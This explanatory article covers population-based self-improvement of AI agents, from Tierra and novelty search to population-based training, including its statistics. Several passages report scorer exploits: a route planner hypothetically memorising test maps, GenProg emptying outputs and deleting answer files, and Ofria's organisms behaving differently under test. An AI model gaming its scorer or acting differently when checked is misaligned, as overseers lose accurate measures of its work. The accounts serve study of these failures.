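# Self-improvement in populations of AI agents: from population-based training to agents that share their results

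## How a shared selection loop works and what adding agents does

Self-improvement in populations of AI agents is a method in which many AI systems work in parallel, a test scores what each one produces, and the next round builds on the best results. An *agent* is an AI system that works in a loop of taking a step, seeing the result and continuing. In 2026, an agent is usually a language model inside a *harness*, the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let the model act. In older work, the word refers to a single trained network or program. The method descends from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that borrows variation and selection from biology. Researchers have since applied it to neural network training, game-playing systems and agents that write software.

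*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on self-improving AI. The number found in its main search rose from single digits per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Part of the appeal is the idea that a thousand agents will find many more improvements than one. How many more is partly a matter of statistics, and the gain from adding agents is smaller than one might guess.

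### The parts of the loop

Suppose a hundred agents are improving a program that plans routes for delivery vans. Each agent copies the program, changes some of the code and submits the result. A test suite runs each new version on fifty maps and scores it by the percentage of driving distance it saves compared with a standard plan. Then all the agents copy the best version and start editing again.

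The agents and their programs form a *population*, a set whose members vary and are scored and selected together. The *selection loop* is the repeated cycle of making variants, scoring them, keeping some and building the next ones from those. The *scorer* is whatever assigns the scores used for selection. Here it is the test suite, but it can also be a game result, a proof checker or another model. Some systems also keep an *archive* of earlier versions, so that new edits can start from those as well as from the current best. A *lineage* is a chain of versions, each built from the one before. A *shared memory* is a forum, file store or code repository through which agents see one another's results.

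The scorer deserves the most suspicion of all these parts. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement relative to an evaluator, their word for the scorer, because a loop like this has no other measure of "better". If the fifty maps all show flat cities, the agents will produce a planner that works well in flat cities but may not work well in hilly ones.

"Running a hundred agents" can mean different things. With *independent agents*, each one works alone and someone picks the best final result. With a *common pool*, scores decide which versions survive, and every agent builds on the survivors. The agents share only the programs they copy, so they need not know that the others exist. With *shared work*, agents also read one another's notes, partial results and failures during the search. This lets them skip edits that have already failed, which a common pool does not record.

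*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) compares teams of *k* agents that share their work with the best of *k* agents working alone, giving each agent the same resources. The agents in a team are identical and have a common workspace, no assigned roles and no organizer. Reading shared work also uses compute, so a fair test is an *equal-compute comparison*, in which both methods use the same amount. Researchers usually count compute in *tokens*, the units of text a model reads and writes.

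### Better programs, better agents, better procedures

Suppose the route program used to save 10% and now saves 15%. Only the solution has improved, and the agents that edited it are no better than they were before.

If the agents edit a harness instead, one of them might add an instruction to time each part of a program before changing it. If agents with that instruction write better route planners, the loop keeps the instruction. In this case the agent has improved, and the gain should carry over to other programs. A *held-out test*, on tasks that played no part in selection, can check whether it does.

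The procedure that produces agents includes the code that writes new versions of them and the rule that picks which version to copy. To show that a procedure has improved, one must start the old and new procedures from the same agent, give them the same budget, and see which produces the better agent. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) sorts existing systems in a similar way, into searches over programs, edits to an agent's tools and scaffold (another word for harness), and edits to the code that does the improving.

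Only a better agent or a better procedure can make later improvements come faster. Wu, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* that repeated optimization is not by itself recursive improvement. In their view, existing systems retain useful changes and, in limited settings, have improved how they produce the next ones, but nobody has yet established reliable acceleration. The van planner's loop has a fixed end point, since some set of routes is the shortest. An *open-ended* system keeps producing things that are both new and worth learning from, with no fixed end point.

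### What the best of many is worth

Independent agents have the simplest arithmetic. Let each agent hand in one version of the route program, let the scorer be perfectly accurate, and let the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 10% saved and a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected best of *N* such scores, in standard deviations above the mean, is

m(N) = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. In words: one agent scores x, the other N − 1 all score less, and any of the N may be the one on top. A short post, *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), gives the integral in a general form that a computer can evaluate for any N, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the values for up to 200 draws.

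On average, the best of 10 agents is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. The best route planner therefore saves 13.1% with 10 agents, 15.0% with 100, 16.5% with 1,000 and 17.7% with 10,000. Going from 10 agents to 100 adds 1.9 percentage points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000 more agents and adds 1.2. Even the best of ten billion agents would be only about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean.

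(This depends on the bell curve. If the task is one that an agent either solves or doesn't, and each has one chance in a thousand, then 10 agents succeed 1% of the time, 100 agents about 10%, and 1,000 agents 63%. For rare breakthroughs, numbers count for much more.)

A common pool would be expected to do better because the agents gain from picking the best version in every round. Suppose every edit changes its parent's score by a random amount that averages zero, again with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a hundred agents make ten edits each. If each agent works alone and keeps only the edits that help, the best of the hundred ends up roughly 19 points above the start. If all hundred instead copy the best version after every round, each round adds 5 points and the total is 50, for the same number of edits and scorings.

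That calculation optimistically assumes that a good program is as easy to improve as a bad one. If the average edit lowered the score by 5 points, the best of a hundred edited programs would on average only match their parent. Harmful edits are common in practice. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, and after the first round only 4 to 39% of rewrites beat the version before them.

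### When the agents resemble one another

Copies of one language model learned from the same text, so they will tend to try the same edits and miss the same ideas. A thousand copies will therefore tend to cover fewer ideas than a thousand independent searchers would.

If any two agents' scores have correlation *r*, each score can be split into a part that all agents share in a given run, which makes up a fraction *r* of the variance, and a part specific to one agent, which makes up the remaining 1 − *r*. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so picking the winner gains nothing from it. Selection acts only on the individual part, whose standard deviation is √(1 − *r*) times that of the full score, so the expected lead of the best agent shrinks by the same factor. *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) gives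 the general version, deriving the results for equally correlated scores from those for independent ones.

| Agents | Lead of the best in standard deviations, independent | Same, with r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |

At r = 0.75, a thousand agents gain about as much as twelve independent ones, which have an expected lead of 1.63.

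Agents that trade in prediction markets give some idea of whether a correlation of 0.75 is realistic. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that forecasting errors had a correlation of about 0.70 between agents running the same model and 0.40 between agents from different model families. By the formula above, a thousand agents would be worth about 16 independent ones at 0.70 and about 100 at 0.40. The comparison is loose because the formula is for scores in a search, not forecasting errors, but it suggests that mixing models may help more than adding copies.

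The same paper also reports a much harsher discount for groups that average their answers, in which N agents count as N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. By that measure, groups of 5 to 40 forecasting agents all counted as about 1.4 independent agents, and accuracy stayed flat as the groups grew. At r = 0.75, a thousand agents count as 1.3 independent agents for averaging and 12 for search. The discount is harsher for averaging because averaging can't cancel errors that the agents share, while a search needs only one agent to find something unusual.

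*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) makes a related argument using a count of "effective channels", roughly the number of distinct contributions in a group's outputs. On the benchmark ARC, the voting set-up with the most channels (1.52) was the most accurate, at 87.5%, compared with 81.3% for the one with the fewest (1.20). But of the two set-ups in between, the one with more channels was less accurate, so the count is at best a rough guide to accuracy.

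The correlation r is also not a fixed property of a model. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) starts from earlier findings that language-model agents conform when they interact, and lets r vary with team size. An agent that reads the leader's notes gains information, but its attempt is no longer independent.

### When the scores are noisy

Some versions of the route planner will do well on the fifty maps by luck. If true quality varies between versions with a standard deviation of 2 points, as before, and luck adds an error with the same standard deviation, half the variance of the scores is noise. Among a hundred versions, the winner then appears to lead the average by 7.1 points, but only half of that, about 3.5 points, is real. An exact scorer would have found a version with a real lead of 5.0 points, so the noise exaggerates the reported gain and reduces the real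 one.

Under the breeder's equation, which Hu and Tang borrow from animal breeding, the expected true lead equals the measured lead times the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the resulting disappointment for decisions in general. Adding agents widens the gap between the measured and true leads. With a thousand versions instead of a hundred, the winner's measured lead rises by 2.1 points and its true lead by 1.0. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) points out that if all the versions are equally good, the one with the highest score is the one with the largest error in its favor.

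*When Agents Disagree* (2026) models the effect of the scorer with a single number, s, which measures how well a group can pick out its best member's output. The expected quality of the result is s times the quality of the best output plus (1 − s) times the average quality. At s = 0, the expected quality is just the average, so adding a worse-than-average agent lowers it, even if that agent occasionally produces excellent output.

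Hu and Tang measured the effect in running loops. In each generation, small Qwen models wrote four rewrites of their own instruction, scored them on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The researchers also scored the results on 600 held-out questions. The loop's final score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions for selection, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. When a newer model started from an instruction that was already good, the loop's score rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

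Those loops, like most systems, reuse the same questions every generation, so a version that scored well by luck keeps that score, and later versions have to beat it. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It could make a loop less likely to accept harmful edits or leave it stuck with a mediocre version, and their data do not show which. They also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, but over whole runs none did better than keeping whichever version scored higher. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

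Adding scorers helps less than expected, for the same reason that adding agents does. Averaging many judges' scores removes their independent noise but leaves the errors they share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language-model judges amounted to about 2.2 independent votes, with a ceiling near 2.6 for any number of similar judges. The worst kind of shared error is a *scorer exploit*, also known as reward hacking, which is a way to get a high score without doing the task the scorer was meant to measure. For example, a route planner might recognize the fifty maps and print stored answers. Repeating the same test would not reveal the exploit, because the planner would get the same high score each time.

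### How copying uses up variety

In a common pool, the best member fills the population with copies of itself, at a speed that is easy to calculate. Under *tournament selection*, a common rule in evolutionary computation, the system fills each place in the next generation by drawing a few members at random and copying the best of them. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, calculated the *takeover time* for this rule, which is the number of generations until copies of a single best member make up essentially the whole population.

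Let Q be the share of the population that is not a copy of the best. A place goes to one of these lesser members only if all *s* members in its tournament come from that share, which happens with probability Q^s. So Q turns into Q^s after one generation and Q^(s^t) after t generations. Solving for the takeover time gives, for a population of n,

t ≈ (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

which is 12.8 generations for a thousand members and tournaments of two. At first the copies double: two, four, eight. After ten generations there are about 640, after twelve about 980, and by the thirteenth nothing else is left. Ten thousand members would hold out for 16.5 generations, so a tenfold larger population buys fewer than four more. With tournaments of ten, a thousand members last 3.8 generations. The van agents, who all copy the single best version, get there in one.

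The formula covers only selection. Real agents also keep editing, so after a takeover the members differ in detail, but they all descend from one program. This is *diversity collapse*, the loss of variety when most of a population descends from, or copies, a few solutions. Common descent raises r in the earlier arithmetic, so a thousand agents start to count as a handful. The collapse also discards designs that scored badly at first but might eventually have done better. An archive exists largely to keep such designs available.

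A population loses variety even when no member is better than any other. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) studies this case, in which chance alone decides who leaves copies. If a thousand random draws fill a thousand places, about 37% of members leave no copies, and repeating this often enough makes the population uniform. Noisy scores weaken selection and delay convergence. *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* (Miller and Goldberg) presents a model to predict this effect.

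Goldberg and Deb discuss using larger populations or several separate populations to slow takeover, but warn that neither is a general solution. The same concern appears in work on language-model agents, where *SwarmResearch* (2026) gives the agent that organizes its searchers a standing instruction to avoid "idea collapse".

### What the arithmetic cannot settle

In the toy calculation, selection yielded 50 points and independent agents with the same budget yielded 19, but the calculation assumed that programs never get harder to improve. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), the gaps between search strategies widen and narrow as the budget grows, and on some tasks a different strategy takes the lead, so a result at one budget may not hold at another.

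Sharing can help agents beyond what they gain from copying the best, by keeping them from repeating failures, but it can also make them all alike. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* suggests that the benefit of sharing may be smaller where agents cannot verify intermediate progress.

Nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed concern systems in which a human still audits the outcomes. Without that audit, an exploit of the scorer that earned the top score would fill a population of a thousand in the same thirteen generations as a real improvement, because takeover depends only on the score.

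## Before 2017: evolving programs and rewarding novelty

Researchers were evolving populations of small computer programs more than two decades before anyone trained deep neural networks in much the same way. In these experiments, some populations lost their diversity and some programs exploited flaws in how they were scored. Later systems still use several of the remedies for these problems.

### Tierra

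In 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer full of programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time and memory. Tierra does not score the programs. Selection happens only because some programs make more copies of themselves than others before they die.

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes a memory of about 60,000 instructions in which programs take short turns on the processor. When the memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, and both age and errors bring a program closer to deletion. Copying is slightly unreliable, so some offspring differ from their parents. Ray started each run with a single 80-instruction program that measures its own length, reserves a block of memory that size and copies itself there. He used a simulated machine partly because programs that evolved on a real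 one might become viruses that are hard to eradicate.

Programs in Tierra cannot overwrite one another, but they can run one another's code, and parasites that did so soon appeared. Ray shows how a single flipped bit can create one. The original program marks the start of its copying routine with one short pattern and its own end with another. The flip turns the first pattern into the second, so the program calculates its length as 45 instructions and leaves the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring is a parasite. It cannot reproduce alone, but if an intact program lies nearby in memory, it runs that program's copying routine. Because the parasite is shorter, each copy takes less processor time.

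Programs of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted the parasites, followed by parasites of 51 instructions that got past the resistance. In other runs, "hyper-parasites" captured the processor of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves. After the hyper-parasites had driven the parasites extinct, programs evolved that could reproduce only next to similar programs, followed by cheaters that settled between these neighbors and captured their processors. Ray had not programmed any of these behaviors. Stepney and Hogeweg conclude that parasites appear inevitable in evolving systems of replicators.

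The parasites also kept the population varied. Ray turned mutation off and started a run with programs of twenty different lengths. After 30 million instructions, only eight lengths remained. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, sixteen lengths remained, including the parasite's.

Still, innovation levelled off. In runs that favored small programs, the shortest had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 processor steps, compared with 839 for the original. In other runs, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions however long the run continued, apparently because no small change improved them further. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, report that Tierra and similar systems all struggled to keep producing anything new. The cause was still unsettled. The usual explanation was that the simulated worlds were too simple, but Lehman and Stanley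 suspected selection itself, since strong selection removes any departure from what already works, including those that might have led to something new.

### Tests that evolve along with the programs

While Ray let his programs evolve freely, Daniel Hillis of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines wanted to find a *sorting network* that could sort any 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps two numbers if they are in the wrong order. Between 1962 and 1969, mathematicians had reduced the number of comparisons from 65 to 60.

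Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, evolved populations of 65,536 sorting networks for up to 5,000 generations. He scored each network by the share of sample inputs it sorted correctly, and the better half reproduced. The best network needed 65 comparisons. One or a few good solutions took over the population early, and improving on them meant first accepting worse ones. After the first few generations, almost every viable network also sorted most of the sample inputs correctly, so the scores did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones.

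Hillis therefore let the tests evolve too. In a second population, each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test inputs, and it scored a point for every input that its opposing network failed to sort. Whenever a flawed network became common, tests that exposed the flaw spread. In the route-planning example, the fifty maps would evolve toward the terrain that the leading planner handles worst. The best network evolved this way needed 61 comparisons, one more than the record. Runs with a fixed scorer tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with evolving tests showed no such tendency after tens of thousands.

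This evidence comes from one problem and the best result from each method, and Hillis had given all the networks the first 32 comparisons of known good solutions. Co-evolution can also fail. According to Lehman and Stanley, populations can settle into a mediocre standoff, cycle through the same strategies, or "disengage" when one side gets too far ahead. If every network fails every test, they all have the same score and selection can't favor any of them. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) suggests making the parasites less virulent as a remedy, and reports encouraging results on sorting networks.

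### Islands

An *island model* slows diversity collapse by splitting the population into islands that evolve separately, with a few members occasionally moving between them. With tournaments of two, each island of a hundred members becomes uniform in about 9 generations, compared with about 13 for a single population of a thousand, but ten such islands can settle on ten different winners.

Migration then brings the best members of each island together. *Island Models*, a chapter in the guide to the Watchmaker software library, points out that even a weak immigrant can be useful, because *crossover*, which combines parts of two parents, may produce offspring better than either. The migration rate matters because constant migration merges the islands back into one population, while no migration leaves them as independent runs with fewer members each.

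Whitley, Rana and Heckendorn (1998) note in *The Island Model Genetic Algorithm* that researchers often reported better results from islands than from one large population, but had argued only informally that diversity was the reason. They raise another possible explanation, which is that many of the test problems were separable, meaning that a search can solve them part by part.

Hillis's experiment also suggests that preserving variety may not be enough to keep a population improving. His networks were placed on a grid and mated only with near neighbors, which works somewhat like a set of islands. Before he added parasites, equally good solutions sometimes occupied different areas of the grid, but crosses between them were not viable and the population usually stopped improving.

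### Searching for novelty

Islands and evolving tests still reward progress toward a goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued that this reward can prevent programs from reaching the goal. A score typically measures how close a program is to the objective, but the intermediate designs that lead there, which Lehman and Stanley call *stepping stones*, may be far from it, so selection may discard them. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, where you free your fingers by pushing them together, although the obvious thing to do is pull them apart. They call a problem *deceptive* if following the score leads away from the solution, and they expect more ambitious goals to be more deceptive.

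Stanley got the idea from Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures by choosing which ones to breed. He was breeding variants of an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like wheels, and he soon had a picture of a car (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*). Someone trying to evolve a car would have had no reason to keep the alien face.

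*Novelty search* takes the argument to its extreme by dropping the objective and selecting for behavior that differs from what came before. The novelty of a program x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbors,

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), with i running from 1 to k

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbor among the current population and an archive of earlier novel programs. The distance is between behaviors, so two very different programs that do the same thing count as the same. Programs with a high ρ reproduce, and those above a threshold also enter the archive, which discourages the search from going back over old ground.

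Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots, each controlled by a small neural network, that had to find their way through a maze. In the ordinary version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the exit. In the novelty version, it scored higher the farther it finished from where other robots had finished. Both versions otherwise used the same evolutionary algorithm and settings. The harder maze had dead ends that ran close to the exit, so a robot had to move away from the exit before it could reach it.

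| Selection on the hard maze | Runs that solved it, of 40 |
|---|---|
| Novelty | 39 |
| Closeness to the exit | 3 |
| Random | 4 |

Rewarding closeness to the exit did no better than choosing parents at random. On an easier maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 56,000 for rewarding closeness.

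Novelty search still depends on human judgment, however. Lehman and Stanley defined a robot's behavior as its final position, which suits a task about reaching a place. When they defined behavior as distance from the exit instead, robots at opposite ends of the maze could count as identical, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

### One winner for each kind of solution

One objection to novelty search is that there are endless ways to be different and most are useless. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing some of the maze's outer walls, which let robots earn novelty by wandering off in a slightly new direction. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, while rewarding closeness to the exit solved it in 2. With the walls in place, novelty search still worked well when 400 numbers described each robot's path. In this task, at least, the trouble came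 from the unlimited supply of easy novelty more than from the number of measurements used to describe behavior.

Mouret and Clune (2015) state the objection more generally in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, saying that novelty search does not work well in very large behavior spaces. One answer is to reward quality too, but only among similar solutions, so that a butterfly's speed is compared with that of other butterflies and not bears. Lehman and Stanley had already tried this by comparing each creature's performance with that of its 15 nearest neighbors in behavior.

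Mouret and Clune's own method, *MAP-Elites*, does the same thing more simply, with a grid:

1. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features, and divides each feature into ranges. For the route planner, performance could be the distance saved, and the features could be the planner's running time and the number of vans it uses. With ten ranges for each, the grid has 100 cells.
2. The algorithm generates some random solutions, measures their features and performance, and puts each one in the matching cell. If several land in the same cell, only the best stays.
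3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the solution there.
4. It measures the copy and finds the cell that matches the copy's features, which may be far from its parent's.
5. If that cell is empty or holds something worse, the copy takes it. Otherwise the algorithm throws the copy away. It then returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the best planner saves 15% but is slow, and a new, very fast one saves 6%. If all planners compete in one pool, the fast one is eliminated. On the grid, it stays if the other planners in its cell save less than 6%, and its descendants may eventually beat the slow one. The grid also limits wandering, because a new kind of behavior is enough to get a solution into a cell only while that cell is empty. After that, a solution has to be better than the one already there.

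Mouret and Clune compared methods on small neural networks that had to recognize patterns, giving each method the same number of evaluations. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid, and with better solutions, than novelty search with local competition, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm or random sampling. It also found the best single network, even though that was the ordinary algorithm's only goal. They traced the lineages of four solutions and found that the ancestors had often passed through distant parts of the grid, as the stepping-stone argument would predict. They called the paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo the experiments.

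The method can require many evaluations. With six features and five ranges each, a grid has 15,625 cells, and the basic algorithm spends as much effort on uninteresting occupied cells as on promising ones. Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, tried to reduce the number of evaluations by exploiting likely similarities between the best solutions in different cells. Grids and islands both reappear in AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system in which language models rewrite programs. Archives of agents that rewrite their own code also keep weaker members, for similar reasons.

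### When programs satisfied the scorer and not the designer

One team used MAP-Elites to collect ways for a six-legged robot to walk, sorted into cells by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The algorithm found a way to walk without any foot touching the ground, in which the robot flipped onto its back and used its elbows. The team had assumed that this cell would stay empty. Lehman, Clune and colleagues include this among 32 first-hand accounts of surprises in digital evolution. They count it as a legitimate solution, but in many of the other accounts the program got its score without doing the task.

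In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but some evolved into tall, rigid towers that simply fell over, a few of them somersaulting to travel farther, so Sims had to let the creatures settle before measuring their speed.

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, produced several exploits. Researchers asked it to fix a sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the scorer compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files. Because of the way the test was written, this gave every program in the population a perfect score, so the exploit did not have to spread by copying.

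Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying programs, wanted to block mutations that made them copy faster. His system paused after each mutation, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then varied the inputs to match normal conditions. That helped, but programs then evolved to randomly skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying speed in the normal environment and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

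These accounts cannot show how often such things happen, because the organizers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose the best from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd occurred. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that surprise is "common, rather than a rare exception", and suggest a survey to measure it. The collection's breadth gives their conclusion some support, since it covers work by more than 50 researchers on everything from lens design to video games. Lehman and colleagues also argue that many cases never appear in journals, because researchers fix the scorer and publish only the final, successful experiment. But the collection includes only what people noticed, often by watching a video or reading the code, so it cannot show how many exploits went unseen.

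## 2017: population-based training of neural networks

The evolved programs of the 1990s and 2000s improved only through random changes and selection. Neural networks can also learn by *gradient descent*, which adjusts a network's internal numbers, its *weights*, in many small steps that reduce its errors. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, combined this kind of learning with selection. In population-based training (PBT), a population of networks trains in parallel, and from time to time the weakest members copy the strongest.

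### Settings that are costly to choose

Before a network starts training, someone has to choose its *hyperparameters*, the settings that control how it learns. The best known is the *learning rate*, which scales the size of each update to the network's weights. If it is too high, the weights overshoot good values, and if it is too low, training is very slow. A single run can take days or weeks, so choosing hyperparameters by trial and error takes a lot of computing time.

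Random search trains many networks at once with different settings and keeps the best one, so most of the compute goes to networks it discards. Sequential methods use the results of finished runs to choose settings for the next run. They generally find better settings, but the researcher has to wait for several full runs, one after another.

Both approaches usually keep each setting constant or change it on a simple schedule fixed in advance, although the best value often changes during training. For example, large steps are useful early on, while smaller ones help refine a good solution later. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, the agent also meets new situations as it improves, which can change the best settings. Trying every schedule is impractical, since ten values at each of ten stages give ten billion schedules.

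### How the method works

1. Create a population of networks with random weights and randomly chosen settings.
2. Train each network by gradient descent for a fixed interval.
3. Score each network. The score can be any measure, including one that gradient descent cannot optimize directly.
4. If a network is in the bottom 20%, replace its weights and settings with those of a random network from the top 20%. Jaderberg and colleagues call this step "exploit", which has nothing to do with scorer exploits.
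5. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random. This is the "explore" step.
6. Go back to step 2 until training ends, then keep the best network.

Each network saves its weights and score to a shared file store that the others can read, so the population needs no central organizer. Training the whole population takes about as long as one training run if there is enough hardware to train all the networks at once.

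Suppose four networks are learning to label photographs, and after each round the worst one copies the best. The numbers here are invented.

| Network | Learning rate, round 1 | Score | Learning rate, round 2 | Score | Learning rate, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 40 | 0.1 | 48 | 0.0192 (copies D) |
| B | 0.03 | 55 | 0.03 | 62 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.01 | 50 | 0.01 | 61 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.001 | 35 | 0.024 (copies B) | 65 | 0.024 |

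D comes last in round 1, so it takes B's weights and 0.8 times B's learning rate. It starts round 2 from a network that scores 55 instead of 35, and reaches 65. A is now last, so it copies D and lowers the rate again. The weights A now holds have trained at 0.03 and then 0.024, and will continue at 0.0192. This unplanned schedule arose because each copy kept the trained weights but changed the learning rate. Three of the four networks now descend from B.

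### The original experiments

Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with populations of the same size whose members never copied one another. For the games, the baseline was random search with the same number of training steps. For translation, it used settings that people had tuned heavily, and for image generation, the best of several hand-designed schedules.

| Task | Networks | Without PBT | With PBT |
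|---|---|---|---|
| 15 DeepMind Lab levels (3D mazes and similar tasks), % of human score | 40 | 93 | 106 |
| 4 Atari games, % of human score | 80 | 147 | 181 |
| 6 StarCraft II mini-games, % of human score | 30 | 36 | 39 |
| English-to-German translation, BLEU score | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation, Inception score | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, and the Inception score uses an image classifier to rate generated pictures. For both tasks, the table shows results on a different test from the one used for selection. The translation gain was 0.52 BLEU points on the selection data and 0.35 on the separate test. The gain in image generation carried over in full.

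Some of the schedules resembled those that experts use. In translation, for example, the learning rate started low, rose about a thousandfold and then decayed. Others were stranger. The rate of *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, rose almost tenfold, fell back to where it had started and then slowly climbed again. To check that the changes mattered, the researchers also trained DeepMind Lab agents with PBT's final settings held constant throughout. These agents did worse than those trained with full PBT.

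Another experiment tested the effects of copying weights and copying settings separately, using 20 networks on four DeepMind Lab levels. The average score was 58 with random search, 43 when networks copied only settings, 55 when they copied only weights, and 68 when they copied both. Jaderberg and colleagues report some gain from copying weights alone, but it beat random search on only two of the four levels. Copying settings alone may do badly because a learning rate that suits a well-trained network may not suit a less trained one.

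In the Atari experiments, PBT gained more than random search from a larger population in three of the four games, and about the same in the fourth. Going from 10 networks to 80 raised the best Ms. Pac-Man score by 63% with PBT (from 5,509 to 9,001) and by 15% with random search (from 5,635 to 6,506). Each condition had only three repeats, but the pattern fits the route-planner example, in which a common pool did better than independent agents.

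However, with only 10 networks, PBT did worse than random search on two of the four games. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute such results to a lack of variety. Their family trees for an Atari population and an image-generation population show that all the final networks in each population descended from a single initial network, although several families had survived for a long time.

### Why early winners can be the wrong ones

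Lowering the learning rate usually raises the score at once, because smaller steps let the weights settle into the nearest good solution. Smaller steps also make it harder to leave that solution for a better one. Suppose lowering the rate now gains 5 points in this interval and 1 in the next, while waiting gains 2 in this interval and 8 in the next. Waiting gains more in total, 10 points to 6, but selection after the first interval removes the networks that waited. In the four-network example, A might have had the best prospects when it was replaced.

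*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) reports this on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs. A good hand-tuned schedule kept the learning rate high for the first 30 passes through the data, but PBT began lowering it almost immediately. New networks trained on the PBT schedules averaged 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for the hand-tuned schedule.

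The weakness can stay hidden in short experiments. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, trained populations of 32 agents to control simulated bodies such as a humanoid and a four-legged "ant". After 50 million steps, PBT was ahead of random search on three of five tasks. After a billion steps, it was behind on four:

| Score after a billion steps | Random search | PBT | Multiple-frequencies PBT |
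|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

One PBT run on Humanoid stopped improving after 340 million steps. Agents on this task can get stuck in local optima, such as running on one leg, where any change of gait lowers the reward at first.

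Doulazmi and colleagues distinguish *hyperparameter collapse*, in which hyperparameters drift toward values that improve performance quickly, from diversity collapse. To isolate diversity collapse, they gave every agent the same fixed hyperparameters and let the population copy only weights. On some tasks, PBT still performed worse than 32 agents that trained alone, so copying can hurt performance even when there are no hyperparameters to tune.

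On other tasks, copying weights helped even without tuning. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of luck, and an agent that happens to discover a useful movement can pass it on through its copied weights. Unlike a lucky test score, such a discovery reflects a real skill. Part of PBT's advantage therefore comes from spreading lucky discoveries rather than finding better settings.

### Selecting for the longer term

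Selecting less often gives networks that improve slowly at first more time, but it also leaves poor networks running for longer, and without selection PBT becomes random search. Doulazmi and colleagues tried selecting every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. The 50-million-step interval worked best on Humanoid, and the 25-million-step interval worked best on HalfCheetah.

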